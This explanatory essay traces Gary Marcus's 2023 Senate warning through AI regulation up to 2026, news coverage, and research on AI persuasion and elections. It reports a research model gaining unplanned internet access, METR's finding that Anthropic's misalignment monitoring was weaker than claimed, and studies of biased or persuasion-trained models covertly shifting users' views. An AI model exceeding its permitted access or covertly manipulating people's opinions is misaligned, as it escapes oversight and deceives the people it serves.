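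That month a House committee proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Marcus considered the states "probably our last hope". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. California then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with a similar law in December 2025. Neither law requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

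The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act does not require government approval for these models either, contrary to the premise of Cruz's question. But under its timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the company if it refuses. This is the nearest thing in law to the recall power Marcus wanted.

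The White House turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

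By early December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which makes it the closest to the FDA-style review Marcus proposed. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

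### Assessors, pauses and METR's review

"Trust us" no longer describes the leading companies as well as it did in 2023. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. The company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

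Both companies have also paused or delayed model development. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

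Amodei also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This moratorium on deployment comes closer to what Marcus asked for, and Microsoft did nothing like it with Sydney. However, Anthropic itself will decide when the filters are good enough.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, is a reason not to leave that judgment to the company. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's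 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review counts partly in Anthropic's favour. By letting outsiders see withheld material and publish such a verdict, the company accepted more scrutiny than OpenAI did in 2023. But METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as the models improve, and nothing obliges the company to act on the criticism.

Rivals that try to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. A law binding all of them would avoid this problem.

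### Which remedies exist

| Marcus's remedy | United States, December 2026 | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of a safety case before wide release | Voluntary; no approval required | The EU requires risk assessment, without prior approval |
| Agency able to recall a product | Absent | The European Commission can ask for a recall and fine a refusal |
| Independent audits after release | Voluntary, with a deadline under the accord | No general duty to hire an outside auditor under the EU's rules for general-purpose models |
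| International body for AI safety | Not a member of any such regulator, as none exists | The United Nations has a scientific panel without regulatory powers |

Public funding for safety research is harder to place in the table. Britain funds model testing by its AI Security Institute, but Marcus had asked specifically for research into new kinds of AI that could reason about human values. The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, is closer to a suggestion by Coons than to the CERN-like body Marcus proposed. Coons had pointed to the UN's climate panel, which gives governments a shared account of the science and leaves them to debate what to do.

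## How the warning was reported, repeated and judged

News outlets differed in how much of the perfect-storm sentence they kept, including its opening clause about "unprecedented opportunities".

### The sentence in the press

TIME printed Marcus's full statement under a headline about Big Tech, which drew attention to the condition that blamed companies. Nation Thailand mentioned the storm in its headline and quoted the full sentence in its article.

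PBS News Hour's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed* (2023) included a clip in which Marcus mentioned the opportunities and then said "we are also facing a perfect storm". The clip ended there, and the presenter introduced Altman. Viewers heard that Marcus saw good and bad in AI, but not what the storm consisted of.

In the interview that followed, Marcus talked about what AI might do for molecular biology, climate change and care of the elderly. He then called current systems "flawed and unreliable" and repeated his call for outside safety checks before mass release. But he was gentler on the companies than he had been that morning. When the presenter, William Brangham, remarked on how quickly they had released their tools, Marcus answered that ChatGPT's popularity "took everybody in the field by surprise". That sounds more like the "widespread adoption" he had spoken of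 in March than like corporate irresponsibility.

The most alarming version of the warning was the headline of Kasperowicz's Fox News report on the hearing, *Senate warned of ‘perfect storm’ leading to emerging AI disaster*. Marcus did not use the words "emerging AI disaster". The headline also quoted "Democracy itself is threatened", which he said near the start of his statement, before giving the perfect-storm warning near the end. The article (Fox News, 2023) never quotes the perfect-storm sentence, but it does report his proposals for a review before release and an agency that could recall faulty systems.

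| Version | "Unprecedented opportunities" | "Perfect storm" | The four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nation Thailand | In the text | Headline and text | In the text |
| PBS News Hour clip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fox News | No | Headline only | Not listed |

Marcus also drew less attention than Altman. The senators were "largely focused on Altman", according to TechCrunch, because he ran one of the most powerful companies in the world and kept asking them to regulate it. Fox News described Altman's admission that the technology could "go quite wrong" as arguably the highlight of the hearing. Marcus had prompted the admission by pointing out that Altman had not named his worst fear.

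### Extinction and research

Someone who read only the Fox headline might think Marcus had predicted the end of humanity. A day later, TMZ's *AI Expert Gary Marcus Says Tech Threatens Our Whole Democracy* (2023) used the phrase "existential threat", but to mean a threat to American democracy.

Others had raised extinction at the hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old Altman remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Marcus also brought up long-term risk, but said, "I don't think that's where we are right now".

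He was more explicit that June. In the AFP report *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Jammot (2023) quoted him as saying he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. A week earlier, Altman and others had signed a one-line statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Marcus had not signed it, and he asked why people who believed in such a risk were working on AI.

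Marcus told AFP he could still imagine a terrible scenario in which someone used AI to cause mayhem in the markets, and the United States wrongly blamed Russia and ended up in a nuclear war. This scenario would not require superhuman AI.

By September 2024 Marcus had become suspicious of talk about AI takeover. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that such scenarios were possible but "not our pressing concerns", and that companies talked about them to distract from harms they did not know how to fix. He named Anthropic's Dario Amodei as perhaps the worst culprit but admitted that he did not know what Amodei really believed, so the charge of deliberate distraction is a guess.

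The other misreading, that Marcus wanted to stop AI research, came up at the hearing. Hawley described the pause letter as a call for a moratorium on "any further AI development". Marcus told him this was "not quite correct", because the letter covered only systems like GPT-5 and supported or was neutral about all other research. He wanted to hold back mass deployment, and he later said that the country surely needed research to keep up with foreign rivals.

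Hawley's mistake is understandable, since the letter would have halted one important line of research. Limits on release could also slow research indirectly, because companies pay for much of it with money they earn, or hope to earn, from products.

### Later uses of the phrase

Marcus quoted the warning in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. The introduction, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Taming Silicon Valley*, gives the four conditions in their Senate wording but leaves out his mention of opportunities, though he says nearby that he loves AI and wants it to succeed. He also misdates the hearing to 18 May.

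In the book, Marcus changes the argument around the quotation. He says that four problems have "culminated" in the perfect storm: flawed technology, companies that do not live up to their talk of responsibility, hype, and a coming "AI oligarchy" that governments have failed to restrain. This list omits wide deployment and adds hype. The addition made his case easier to attack than the Senate sentence, which did not depend on AI being useless. He wrote that the tangible contributions of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, had been limited so far, and later progress could overturn that judgment.

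After the book, the phrase is hard to find even in Marcus's own writing. His May 2025 essay for the hearing's second anniversary covers much of the same ground but does not use it. In that essay, he complained that the country had no national AI agency and no coherent federal response to AI scams, and that "absolutely nothing" was being done about AI-generated misinformation. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order that Marcus thought was close to his proposal for checks before release. In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, Marcus recalled the proposal and wrote that he could not "take credit for causality".

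Marcus has warned of a possible AI bubble since 2023, according to Fortune (2025). The archive page of his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, lists a dozen posts from mid-October to early November 2026. About half concern markets or the finances of AI companies, and none has "perfect storm" in its title.

There is little evidence that anyone took up the phrase apart from Blumenthal, who partly echoed it at the hearing. Technology writers have long used "perfect storm" for risky combinations, including popular home cameras with poor security, so the phrase alone does not suggest that a writer borrowed it from Marcus. Repeating his four conditions together would, but they seem to have appeared mainly in quotations of him.

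### Influence on opinion

Marcus also told the senators that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions", potentially more than social media does. When Hawley asked about manipulation of voters, Marcus cited an experiment on people writing with help from a biased language model. He said it was not yet published or peer reviewed, but the paper reporting it, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), had appeared at a peer-reviewed computing conference the month before.

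Jakesch and his colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their text and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, the participants' stated opinions had shifted the same way.

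This supports Marcus's claim about what such a system can do. But the researchers chose one topic, made the assistant biased on purpose and measured opinions immediately afterwards. Any text making the same arguments might have worked as well.

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested that last possibility in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects that included standardized testing and the death penalty. Biased suggestions that appeared while people were writing shifted their attitudes more than similar arguments shown as ordinary text. Most participants did not notice the bias, so Marcus's word "clandestinely" was fair. Warning participants about the bias did not remove the effect.

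AI can also change people's opinions when it persuades them openly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which Hawley had worried about, had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Marcus had treated false statements and influence on opinion as separate dangers, but training a model to persuade may increase both.

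None of these experiments compared chatbots with social media, so that part of Marcus's forecast remains untested. They also cannot show whether companies bias their products in this way, which is why he wanted outside scientists to see the training data.

### Elections

Marcus told the Senate in May that outsiders would use AI "to affect our elections", which may mean only that they would try. In June he made a stronger forecast, telling AFP that elections were "going to be won by people who are better at spreading disinformation".

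People did try to use AI to influence elections. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, found no deceptive intent in half of the cases they examined from that year's elections around the world. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. It also warned that there was little data, so a small effect could have gone unseen.

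Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The biggest users were therefore domestic campaigns, which is not what Marcus's word "outsiders" suggests.

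Much of this material may not have deceived anyone. Some ads used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026).

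These figures measure spending and disclosure, not how many votes changed. A campaign that spent a million dollars on an AI-made ad might otherwise have spent it on an ordinary one. A researcher would have to compare voters who saw each kind of ad to find the effect of AI.

The evidence about conversations is better. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) that, in an experiment before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. They estimated that this was larger than the usual effect of political video ads. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and voters outside the experiment might not.

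Marcus's first forecast came true, and the second has little support so far. In a third, less often quoted, he told the senators that the more chatbots invent things, "the more that anybody can deny anything". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this with more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Video may become less effective against such denials as people grow more familiar with convincing fakes.

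### Marcus's record as a forecaster

Critics have often said that Marcus is a bad forecaster. After the hearing, some readers of AI-safety forums complained that senators were listening to a man who had been wrong about nearly everything. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is an easy target because it was published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton criticised Marcus and other sceptics for offering "phony comforts". Newton associated Marcus with the view that language models were a passing folly, and said evidence was mounting that AI was "real and dangerous". Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this was a false choice, because a system that cannot tell what is true can still produce propaganda or help to aim a weapon. He also denied predicting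 that language models would disappear.

Marcus was right about unreliability, one of the four conditions in his warning to the Senate.

His defence of his technical record is less convincing. He wrote that Newton confused fixing a particular example with fixing a whole class of errors. The objection is reasonable, given his point to Blumenthal about test questions in training data, but checking it requires new tests, and models have since done well on many of those. In the same reply he said he would "bet a lot" that returns on language models were diminishing "now or very soon". The slowdown he expected did not come. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Developers have changed their methods as well as enlarging their models, so the rise does not show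 what size alone could have achieved.

Marcus has been fairly good at predicting which of AI's faults would last, but poor at predicting how fast it would improve. He told Senator Booker that, before GPT-4 came out, he had written that it would hallucinate and be a good tool for misinformation. GPT-4 did hallucinate, and its successors still do.

The perfect-storm sentence has to be tested differently because it is a warning about conditions and contains no date. Marcus said four conditions existed in May 2023, and anyone can check them without knowing when general AI will arrive. The absence of a disaster so far would not make the warning wrong. If Marcus underestimated the companies' systems, that does not help their case, because a more capable system released carelessly can do more damage.

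This defence applies only to the sentence itself. Marcus's statements about what would happen to elections and public opinion were forecasts, and senators would have little reason to act on a warning that no outcome could count against.
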